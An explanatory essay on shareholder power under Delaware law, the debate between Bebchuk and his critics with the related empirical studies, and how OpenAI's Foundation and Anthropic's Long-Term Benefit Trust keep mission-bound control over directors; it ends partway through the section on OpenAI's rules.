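# Shareholder Democracy and Mission-Bound Control of AI Labs

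## How shareholders control a company, and how a mission can be placed above them

Shareholder democracy is the idea that shareholders hold a company's management to account by electing its directors and replacing them when they do badly. American corporate law starts from this idea, though scholars have argued for decades over how well the elections work. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, is the best-known advocate of giving shareholders more power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have instead given shareholders less. Both raise money from investors who expect a return, but let people whom the investors did not choose appoint directors, so that a public mission can come before profit. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors at OpenAI, and a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust does so at Anthropic.

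OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, the leading American jurisdiction for company law. Delaware law sets the usual powers of shareholders and how founders can limit them.

### What shareholders can and cannot decide

In Delaware, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter (the company's founding legal document) provides otherwise (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*, section 141(a)). Shareholders therefore cannot order the company to launch a product, pay a dividend or dismiss its chief executive. Law professor Lynn Stout's *The Mythical Benefits of Shareholder Control* (2007) points out that, by default, they vote only to elect directors and to approve or block fundamental changes, such as mergers, that the directors must first propose.

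The election rules are in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter. A company holds a meeting each year to elect directors, and if the meeting is more than thirty days overdue, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, even if they fall short of a majority. The holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director at any time, with or without a reason.

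Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out two steps for changing a company's charter. The board must first adopt a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable. Then the holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock must approve it, so an unvoted share counts as a vote against. Apart from minor matters such as a change of name, neither the board nor the shareholders can amend the charter alone. Founders can make parts of the charter even harder to change. If it requires, say, an 80% vote for some action, only an 80% vote can remove that requirement. And if an amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class vote on it separately and can block it.

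### Why owners need a check on managers

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that company directors are "managers rather of other people's money than of their own" and so watch over it less anxiously than partners watch over their own. Building on this observation, *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guarantees of good behavior), and the "residual loss" from agent decisions that still differ from those the principal would want.

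Suppose shareholders spend $2 million a year checking the managers' work, the managers spend $1 million on guarantees, and the chief executive's pet projects still destroy $5 million of value. Agency costs then total $8 million. Spending more on monitoring makes sense only while each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of waste, so even well-run companies have some agency costs.

The law itself provides one check, fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who manages another's affairs to act for the other's benefit. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate. But as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, judges defer to the business decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully, under the business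 judgment rule. A shareholder who sues over a director's self-dealing therefore has some hope of winning, while a suit over an honest mistake will usually fail.

Lawyers disagree over how well the economists' picture fits. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes directors as agents for the stockholders. Stout considered this a mistake because a principal has the legal right to control an agent, whereas directors are largely free of shareholders' control and owe duties to the firm as a whole. Stout's account describes the legal powers more accurately. If shareholders can neither give directors orders nor win a lawsuit over poor judgment, their main remedy is to elect different directors.

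### Replacing a board

Instead of attending the annual meeting, most shareholders of a large company sign a proxy, a document that authorizes someone else to cast their votes. A proxy contest is a campaign to collect enough proxies to elect rival directors. The challenger pays for the campaign, while the sitting directors can spend the company's money to keep their seats. Small shareholders often ignore the contest because they have little to gain from studying the candidates. Stout opposed Bebchuk's proposals to make such contests easier. Both accepted that shareholders in companies with scattered ownership have little power to remove directors, but they disagreed about whether that is a defect.

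Proxy contests matter most in hostile takeovers, in which a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. The board can adopt a "poison pill", a plan that lets all other shareholders buy new stock at a discount once any one buyer's stake passes a set threshold. Passing the threshold would be ruinous for the bidder, and only the board can cancel the plan. So the bidder must first win control of the board in a proxy contest, with the votes of shareholders who want to sell.

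Suppose a company has seven directors and 100 million shares, each with one vote, and a bidder controls 51 million votes through its own shares and proxies. If all seven seats are up for election at the annual meeting, each of the bidder's candidates receives 51 million votes and no rival can receive more than 49 million, so the bidder wins every seat in one day. The Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2024) lets shareholders act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, so the bidder may not have to wait for the meeting. Some charters provide for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. The other 49% could then win three seats, but the bidder would still win four and control the board.

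A staggered board can keep a bidder from winning control in a single election. The charter divides the directors into classes, usually three, and only one class stands for election each year. If seven directors are divided into classes of two, two and three, the bidder can win at most three seats at the first meeting, and it needs four. It must then keep its majority of shareholder votes for about another year and win again.

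Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, call a staggered board "effective" when a bidder cannot avoid waiting through two elections to win control. Shareholders must be unable to remove directors without cause, such as misconduct, which is Delaware's default rule for staggered boards. They must also be unable to enlarge the board and fill the new seats themselves. Finally, the staggering must be in the charter, which shareholders cannot amend without the board, and not only in the bylaws, the company's secondary rules, which shareholders can usually amend alone. The bidder then has to keep its offer open through two widely spaced elections, while prices, financing and shareholders' views may change. In a database of every hostile bid for a US company from 1996 to 2000, Bebchuk and colleagues found no case in which a bidder took control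 of an effective staggered board by winning elections. The data are about 25 years old, but the legal mechanism is the same today.

Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried to shorten the wait in 2010 during its bid for Airgas, whose shareholders elected three of its nine directors each year. Air Products proposed a bylaw that moved Airgas's next annual meeting to January, four months after the last one. More shareholders voted for the bylaw than against it, but the Delaware Supreme Court struck it down. According to *Airgas Inc v Air Products and Chemicals Inc*, a case summary by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, the judges held that four months could not count as "annual" on any reading and that the bylaw cut the directors' three-year terms far too short.

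Dual-class shares are a stronger barrier. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. Suppose the founders of the same seven-director company hold 9.13 million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 90.87 million shares with one vote each. The founders own about 9% of the company but cast 50.1% of the votes. A bidder could buy every other share, more than 90% of the company, and still win none of the seven board seats at any annual meeting. Waiting would not help unless the founders sold shares or the charter ended their extra votes after a set time. Google went public with dual-class shares in 2004.

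### Three devices for putting a mission first

Neither of these barriers commits a company to any purpose. A staggered board only delays shareholders, and founders with extra votes may use those votes to pursue profit, prestige or anything else. To bind a company to a mission, its founders have to give power to people charged with pursuing that mission and keep investors from replacing them.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who were not chosen by investors but can override them for the sake of a company's mission. As they reconstruct it, the case for guardians rests on three beliefs: that the company should benefit society as well as those who do business with it, that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to ensure this, and that guardians can. They doubt the third belief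 and describe guardians as "agents without principals". Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

Companies with a mission-minded owner are fairly common, but most avoid a sharp conflict between the mission and investors. Fried and Reiter note that Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no outside investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do, but the missions of the trust and the foundation that control these companies fit well with making money. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission was plainly at odds with investors' interests from the start.

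#### A nonprofit that chooses its own directors

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may have voting members who elect its board, but if its charter and bylaws provide for none, the sitting directors choose their own successors. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the governing body of a nonprofit of this type can amend the charter by majority vote, unless the charter requires the members' approval. The main outside check is the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf.

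A nonprofit can control a business by holding most of its voting power or a special class of stock that elects its directors. The rules of shareholder democracy still formally apply, since a shareholder elects and removes the directors, but that shareholder is an organization with a mission and no owners of its own.

#### A purpose trust with a special voting share

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so the law has to specify who can enforce it. Under Delaware's *House Bill No. 103*, which took effect in August 2025 and also covers older trusts, the trust's terms may name an "enforcer", and the Court of Chancery appoints one if there is none. Unless the terms provide otherwise, someone with a specific interest in the trust's purpose may ask the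 court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but someone with only "a general public interest" may not. The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. As a result, almost everyone may be unable to sue to enforce a trust created for the good of humanity.

A trust's power over a company comes from the stock it holds. A Delaware charter can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The class can consist of a few shares with almost no financial value. If a trust owns all of them, the investors who own the rest of the stock cannot vote out the trust's directors without cause.

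Anthropic's Trust works in this way. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft it as the company's outside counsel, describe its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They compare the trustees, who choose their own successors after the first group, to the directors of a hospital. They also report that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough, may enforce the Trust. So if the trustees neglected the mission, the parties entitled to sue them would be the company they are meant to watch and investors who might well gain from the neglect.

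#### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with wider duties. Delaware's law on PBCs took effect on August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an online casebook. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in the charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

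Under section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty. Listing makes it far easier to bring a case, though no easier to win one. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, stockholders need $2 billion worth of stock to sue, but once the company lists they need only $2 million, or 0.002%.

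If a plaintiff gets to court, the test favors directors. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board gives up $500 million in profit to delay a product for safety testing, an investor who sues will probably lose, because a sensible person could approve of the delay. If the board instead skips the tests and earns the $500 million, a stockholder who sues over safety will probably lose too, because a sensible person could approve of that decision, given the money at stake and some evidence that the product was safe. The law permits directors to sacrifice profit but seldom compels them to. Even a proven failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter, which makes it easier for the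 company to shield directors from paying damages.

PBCs must also report to their stockholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted the public benefit. The board sets the standards by which it measures its own progress, and the report need not be public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply to a PBC. Its shareholders still elect and remove directors, and if they want more profit they can choose directors who give it more weight. They can drop the public benefit from the charter by the usual two steps, unless the charter sets a higher bar. A PBC without a nonprofit or a trust above it has no mission guardians, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic each combine the PBC form with one of these.

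### Accountability without investors

Fried and Reiter define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace the people in charge. By that definition, guardians who choose their own successors are accountable to nobody outside their own group, unless the charter lets investors end the arrangement, as Anthropic's does for a large majority of its stockholders. Performance pay cannot replace elections here, because nobody has a measure of benefit to humanity comparable to the share price, which a company can use to set a chief executive's bonus.

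If investors cannot hold directors to account through elections, someone else still needs to, because people who serve a mission can also be careless, mistaken or self-interested. Jensen and Meckling found agency problems in universities, unions and government bureaus as well as in companies.

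## Arguments and statistical studies on shareholder power

Bebchuk argues that shareholders rarely manage to replace a board, and that managers could still block many changes shareholders want even if shareholders had an effective power to remove the board. His critics mostly dispute whether giving shareholders more power would help.

### Bebchuk's argument

In *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power*, Bebchuk (2005) starts from the rule that only the board can propose changing the charter or reincorporating in another state. Some changes, such as ending a staggered board, might make a company more valuable but its managers less secure, so managers have little reason to propose them. Shareholders can respond by replacing the directors, but Bebchuk considers this power too weak to secure such changes.

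He had explained why in an earlier draft, *The Case for Empowering Shareholders* (2003). Suppose shareholders are happy with how the managers run the business but want a charter amendment that the managers oppose. If a rival team promises the amendment, shareholders must choose between keeping the managers and getting the amendment. If the board is staggered, the rivals must also win two elections. Shareholders can veto amendments, but a veto only preserves the existing charter. And where several changes would suit both sides, the board can propose the version it likes best and leave shareholders to accept or reject it.

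Bebchuk would let shareholders propose and adopt these changes themselves. To guard against passing moods, the law could require a majority at two annual meetings in a row. Shareholders could also use this power to give themselves a say in "game-ending" decisions to merge, sell all the assets or dissolve the company, which managers may resist because they would lose their positions. They could do the same for "scaling-down" decisions to pay out cash or assets that managers might otherwise spend on building an empire. Bebchuk expects shareholders would seldom need to use these powers, since managers who could lose a vote would usually make the change first.

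He judges all of this by its effect on shareholder value. He writes that he would support a system in which shareholders could not replace directors if companies performed better under it. His argument therefore concerns companies whose purpose is to make money for shareholders. If the rule applied to a public benefit corporation, its shareholders could delete the public benefit from the charter without the board's consent. Mission guardians are there to prevent this kind of change.

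### How often shareholders replace a board

In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, Bebchuk (2003) counted 215 contested campaigns for shareholders' votes between 1996 and 2002. Only about 80 concerned who should run an independent company, and only 10 of those companies were worth more than $200 million.

Bebchuk (2007), in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise*, extended the count to 2005. He started with 303 contested campaigns listed by Georgeson, a proxy solicitation firm, and excluded 74 that did not involve electing directors, 88 that were really about selling the company and 23 about the structure of investment funds. That left 118 attempts to install a team that would run the company differently, about twelve a year among thousands of listed companies.

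| Market value of the company | Contests, 1996–2005 | Won by the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | 61 | 23 |
| $50–100 million | 20 | 8 |
| $100–200 million | 13 | 6 |
| Over $200 million | 24 | 8 |
| All companies | 118 | 45 |

Bebchuk doubts that most shareholders were content with their directors, since hundreds of companies had recently had to correct their published earnings. His main explanation for the lack of challenges is that a challenger pays for the campaign but shares the benefits with every other shareholder. In his example, an investor owns 3% of a $200 million company and could run a campaign for $500,000, with an even chance of winning. After allowing for what the directors would spend on their defense, the contest would raise the company's value by an expected $5 million, of which the investor's share is $150,000. Even if the company repays a winner's costs,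 the investor has a 50% chance of losing $500,000. That is an expected cost of $250,000, so the investor doesn't start a campaign that would benefit shareholders as a group.

Real contests can cost far more. The investment firm Red Zone spent nearly $5 million on bankers, lawyers, travel, mailing and proxy solicitors to win three board seats at the theme park company Six Flags. It also paid a $5.5 million signing bonus to recruit an experienced executive.

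The count may still understate shareholders' influence. Bebchuk expects his proposed powers to work mainly as a threat. Elections could work the same way, and a board that gives in to shareholders early does not appear in his table. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders*, a study of 620 shareholder proposals that won majority support between 1997 and 2004, offers some evidence of this. The proposals were not binding, yet after 2002 boards carried out more than 40% of them, almost double the earlier rate.

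Shareholders have also often succeeded in ending staggered boards. According to *Activism and the Move toward Annual Director Elections* (2012), 62 companies dropped theirs between 1988 and 2002, while 467 proposed or adopted annual elections between 2003 and 2010. Bebchuk ran a project at Harvard that pressed for the change on behalf of institutional investors. Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee (2013) report in *Towards the Declassification of S&P 500 Boards* that the project targeted 89 large companies in 2012 and that 48 agreed to end their staggered boards. Investors achieved this without the new powers Bebchuk wanted, so his claim that existing powers cannot secure unwelcome changes now looks too strong. But the pressure was sometimes slow to work, and Merck and Bristol-Myers each received such proposals for at least 16 years in a row before they gave in.

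### Objections and replies

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, is the main defender of director primacy, the view that final authority over a company should rest with its board. In *Director Primacy and Shareholder Disempowerment*, Bainbridge (2006) accepts Bebchuk's account that shareholders are weak, and welcomes that weakness. He argues that a large company brings together people with different interests and information, so someone has to be able to decide for all of them. If shareholders could review every board decision, real authority would pass to them, though they know less about the business. In his view, holding directors accountable and letting them decide are both valuable, but increasing one reduces the other.

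Bebchuk had answered a version of this argument in his 2003 draft. Directors can tell shareholders what they know and recommend a course, and shareholders can defer to them if convinced, whereas present law makes shareholders defer either way. To the complaint that shareholders would be back-seat drivers, he replies that a decision to end the company is more like selling the car. This is a good answer for rare, separate decisions such as a merger, though it would be a poor one for everyday business, which Bebchuk does not propose that shareholders run.

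Bainbridge also notes that investors keep buying shares in newly listed companies that give them only weak rights, which suggests that they do not value strong ones. Bebchuk replies that most states' laws rule out his arrangement and that a company going public has good reason to avoid unfamiliar terms. When the law gives investors little choice, the terms they accept are weak evidence of what they would prefer.

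A second objection is that shareholders do not all want the same thing. Anabtawi, in *Some Skepticism About Increasing Shareholder Power* (2006), argues that the large investors most likely to use new powers often have private interests that conflict with those of other shareholders. A hedge fund about to raise money for its next fund, for example, may want a quick gain to show clients, even if waiting would earn more. Anabtawi would leave the board in charge to mediate between shareholders.

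*Bebchuk's "Case for Increasing Shareholder Power"* (Mirvis, Rowe and Savitt, 2007) gives the most striking example. In 2004 Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals at a 61% premium, and Mylan's share price fell. Perry Corp., a hedge fund that owned seven million King shares, then bought 9.9% of Mylan so that it could vote for the deal. It used financial contracts to remove all the risk of owning the Mylan stock. Perry was thus Mylan's largest shareholder but had no stake in Mylan's success, and it would profit if Mylan overpaid for King.

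Dent (2010), in *The Essential Unity of Shareholders and the Myth of Investor Short-Termism*, replies that such conflicts are exceptions. Shareholder resolutions generally need a majority, so an investor with a private agenda usually has to win over others who gain only if the share price rises. That makes open plunder unlikely. The majority requirement offers less protection in a close vote, where a 9.9% block could decide the result.

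Mirvis, Rowe and Savitt practise at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a law firm known for defending boards against hostile bidders. They object more broadly that Bebchuk would risk great disruption without proof of a gain. They foresee expensive votes on one rule after another, directors distracted from long-term plans, and capable people refusing to serve. In their experience, directors take their duties seriously, and concern for their reputations also restrains them. They add that the American economy has done very well with boards in charge.

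Their experience is relevant, but their firm's clients are the people whose power is under debate. The American economy's success has too many causes to be strong evidence for one legal rule. Bebchuk can point to Britain, where the law lets shareholders initiate major decisions and large companies with scattered owners still exist. The critics have good grounds, however, to say that the benefit of his reforms is unproven. Lipton and Savitt's *The Many Myths of Lucian Bebchuk* (2007) quotes a draft in which Bebchuk conceded that he could offer no direct evidence of how his election reforms would affect companies' value.

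In *Toward a True Corporate Republic* (2006), Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, looked for a compromise. He wrote from the viewpoint of an open-minded "traditionalist", which he said was not necessarily his own. The traditionalist would give managers freedom to take risks, because investors can spread their money over many companies and so survive the failure of any one. The traditionalist also distrusts the institutions that would cast most of the votes, because pension funds may have political aims and many mutual funds follow the recommendations of advisory firms that have no stake in the company.

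Strine suggests strengthening shareholders' ability to run rival candidates, but only periodically. The two sides nearly agree on this point. Bebchuk's 2007 proposals include an election at least every two years in which shareholders could replace the whole board, put their candidates on the company's ballot and recover their costs if they won, for example, a third of the votes. Even Martin Lipton, a founder of the firm that opposed Bebchuk, had proposed something similar with Steven Rosenblum in 1991, though only once every five years.

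The traditionalist case for tolerating failure is stronger when the losses fall on investors, who can spread their risk across a hundred companies, than when they fall on people harmed by a company's product, who cannot. The case for giving managers wide discretion is therefore weaker at a company that could do great harm to outsiders. Shifting control to shareholders does not solve this problem, because shareholders can diversify their own risk.

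### Would independent boards protect anyone else?

Some defenders of strong boards are concerned with people other than shareholders. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argue, in Anabtawi's summary, that employees, lenders and local communities will commit themselves to a company more readily if its board can balance their interests against those of shareholders, and that the board needs protection from shareholders to do this.

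Bebchuk answers that a protected board has no particular reason to help these groups, because managers' interests overlap too little with theirs. He and Roberto Tallarita developed the point in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Investors elect directors, and directors' pay often includes company stock, so a director who sacrificed profit for employees or the public would gain nothing and might lose their seat. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that allowing directors to consider other groups will change little and may do harm by weakening the case for laws that would protect those groups directly.

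The argument is a serious problem for a public benefit corporation whose directors depend on investors for their seats. It is weaker against a board chosen by a nonprofit or a trust, since those directors do not need to please investors to keep their seats. But directors who own company stock still have a financial reason to favor profit, and removing investors' influence does not by itself give directors a reason to serve the public well.

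### Studies of entrenchment and activism

Researchers have tried to test whether companies do better when their shareholders have more power. Many measure performance by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A higher q means investors expect the company to do more with its assets.

The entrenchment index counts how many of six protections for managers a company has. *Never-Ending Quest for Shareholder Rights* (Catan and Kahan, 2019) lists them: a staggered board, a poison pill, limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter amendments, and "golden parachutes", which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell created the index in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009) after examining 24 provisions at large American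 companies. Companies with higher scores tended to have a lower Tobin's q and had worse stock returns between 1990 and 2003. The other 18 provisions showed no such link.

The study is influential, but it cannot show that the protections caused the low values, since managers of struggling companies have more reason to seek protection. The count is also imperfect, because a board without a poison pill can adopt one almost at once. Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang (2013) later found that the link with stock returns disappeared in the 2000s, while the link with Tobin's q remained. They attributed the disappearance to investors learning to price in good and bad governance.

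Kastiel, in *Lucian Bebchuk and the Study of Corporate Governance*, credits Bebchuk, his former teacher and coauthor, with the first study to associate staggered boards with lower company value. That association alone does not show that staggered boards lower value. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian found in their study of hostile bids that an effective staggered board raised the chance that a target would stay independent from 34% to 61%, and reduced the chance that the first bidder would succeed from 34% to 14%. They estimated that it cut target shareholders' returns by 8–10%. That estimate covers only companies that received hostile bids, so it omits any benefit to companies that never did.

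Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe reached a different result in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017). They followed companies from 1978 onward as the companies adopted or dropped staggered boards, rather than only comparing those that had such boards with those that did not. They found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value. Value tended to rise with adoption at companies that did a lot of research or relied heavily on the commitment of employees, customers or suppliers. They suggest that a protected board can make long-term promises that others will believe. Following companies over time better accounts for lasting differences between them, but companies choose when to change their boards, and whatever prompted a change may also have affected the company's value.

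Hedge fund activism shows the effects of shareholder pressure more directly. An activist fund buys a stake in a company and pushes for changes such as a sale, a new strategy or new directors. Critics say that this raises the share price at first but harms the company later. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), by Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, tested this claim on about 2,000 interventions between 1994 and 2007. It found no decline in operating performance and no reversal of the initial rise in share price during the five years after an intervention. This is good evidence against the claim that activism generally damages companies within five years. It is weaker evidence that activists cause improvement, because they pick their targets and some of these companies would have recovered anyway. Five years may also be too short to judge how activism affects a research project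 that takes ten.

### Companies whose founders keep the votes

Dual-class companies are the closest thing to a large sample of listed companies whose public shareholders cannot replace the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies going public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies going public in 2025, 15 of 31 did. Anthropic followed in 2026 with a special share for its founders.

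In Ritter's figures, weaker shareholder power goes with higher returns among technology companies. Since 1980, those with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with an unusually promising company can demand more control from investors, so the company's promise may explain both the founders' extra votes and the higher returns.

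*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a review published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, concludes that the evidence on how dual-class shares affect company value is still inconclusive. The results depend on the period, the kind of company and the method. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter studied 2,622 companies that went public between 1990 and 1998 and found that the 253 dual-class ones sold at lower prices relative to their earnings. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches. This advantage lasted about six years before turning into a discount, and it appeared only in companies run by relatively young founders.

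This pattern suggests that a founder's control may be most valuable early on, when outsiders know little about the business, and become a burden later. Some scholars, including Bebchuk, therefore favor "sunset" clauses that end the extra votes after a set time. Adams and Ferreira caution that these studies mostly show correlations.

Another study in their review, by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, tested whether founders' votes keep failing chief executives in office by comparing 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The median time from listing until the chief executive left was 5.6 years at dual-class companies and 4.4 at the others. Takeovers explain the whole difference, because bidders bought 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. The yearly chance of a chief executive leaving without a takeover was about the same, at 7.0%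 and 7.6%, and poor performance played a similar part. In a much larger sample, Adams and Ferreira also found no sign that dual-class chief executives last longer. So a board can apparently still discipline a chief executive when public shareholders have few votes, though 79 companies are too few to rule out a modest difference. Many of these boards also included investors with money at stake, which a board of mission guardians may not.

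### Companies owned by foundations

Dual-class founders usually own a large part of their company, so they gain when it does well. The closest statistics on control by people without such a stake come from companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark. Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared these with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

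These results count against the view that a company without profit-seeking owners must decline. They do not show that its managers are accountable, since replacing managers less often could reflect either patience or neglect. Foundations may also have kept the companies that were doing well and sold or closed the others.

The comparison with AI labs is also doubtful because, as Fried and Reiter observe, mission and profit largely align at companies such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and Hershey, the American chocolate maker. Hershey's controlling trust supports a school for children from poor families and can spend more on it when the company earns more. Investors and trustees may disagree over a sale of the business or a dividend, but both want the company to sell chocolate. The good record of such companies is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if guardians thought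 their company's main product was too dangerous to sell.

None of these studies can show whether guardians in that position made the right choice, because they measure stock returns, company value or business performance and leave out harm to outsiders. If a company delays a product for a year because it might injure people who never bought it, its revenue and Tobin's q fall, but the data omit any injuries the delay prevented. Those figures may well improve if the company releases the product and outsiders are harmed.

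## What the legal documents of OpenAI and Anthropic provide

Too few companies resemble OpenAI or Anthropic to make up a large sample, so the best evidence of who controls them comes from their charters, filings and agreements with regulators. The most important questions are who elects the directors, who can remove them, who can change the rules, and what duty the directors owe.

### OpenAI before 2025

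OpenAI's certificate of incorporation set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no stock, and its directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, with a cap on what they could receive. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary, and investors elected no directors. The small board chose and removed its own members and controlled the rules. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring plans, the subsidiary's operating agreement (the contract that serves as a limited liability company's charter) also required directors to put the mission first. OpenAI still had this structure when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in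 2023.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and gave investors ordinary stock without the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the change in court, but both agreed not to object in return for written commitments.

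Delaware's conditions require OpenAI Group's mission to be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation keeps the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors and "the power" to remove them (Delaware News, 2025). The removal power is not "sole" because the company's other stockholders can also remove some directors. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with similar terms, which adds that only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

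Stockholders other than the Foundation need two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold to remove OpenAI directors, and they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. According to Fortune (2026), the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI in 2025 and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, held 27%. If every share carries one vote, stockholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes, and Microsoft had 27/74, or 36.5%, of those. The rest had 63.5%, less than the required 66.7%, so Microsoft alone could block any such removal.

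If the investors did agree and the board had nine directors, they could remove three, but the Foundation would then appoint the replacements, who might share their predecessors' views. The same thing could happen again a year later. Investors can use this power to remove directors but not to choose their replacements. Fortune's statement that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" confuses ownership with control, because the Foundation appoints the whole board while owning about a quarter of the stock.

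The ownership stakes have probably changed since then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was heading toward a valuation of $852 billion after a $122 billion fundraising round. If the round consisted entirely of new shares and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 22.3% and Microsoft's to 23.1%. Microsoft would then have 29.8% of the non-Foundation votes and would need an ally with a small stake to block a removal. OpenAI has also taken a first step toward a stock market listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's statement of June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration document but had not decided on timing. A listing would bring in many new stockholders but would not by itself give them the right to appoint anyone.

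#### Safety decisions and other decisions

Under Delaware's conditions, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues. On everything else, they have the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance the mission against other interests. They must therefore ignore lost revenue when deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but they may consider revenue when setting the price of a subscription.

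This is narrower than the old operating agreement, which put the mission first in every decision. It is stronger than OpenAI's first proposal, which Not For Private Gain describes as letting directors, at best, balance the mission against stockholders' interests in every decision. Much now depends on what counts as a safety question, because some decisions involve both safety and commerce, such as how much computing power to devote to safety research or whether to release a product before a rival does. The directors make the first judgment about which rule applies.

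The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Investors have no vote on these decisions. But Transformer noted at the time of the restructuring that the Foundation and the company had almost identical boards. Directors who approved a release for the company are unlikely to stop it when acting for the Foundation.

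#### Changing the rules and dismissing the chief executive

Investors cannot amend the charter to take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because the Foundation, as the holder of the Class N stock, would vote separately on such an amendment and could block it. The Foundation's own board could give up the right. In that case, the attorneys general are the main outside check, because the commitments are promises to them, not to investors or the public.

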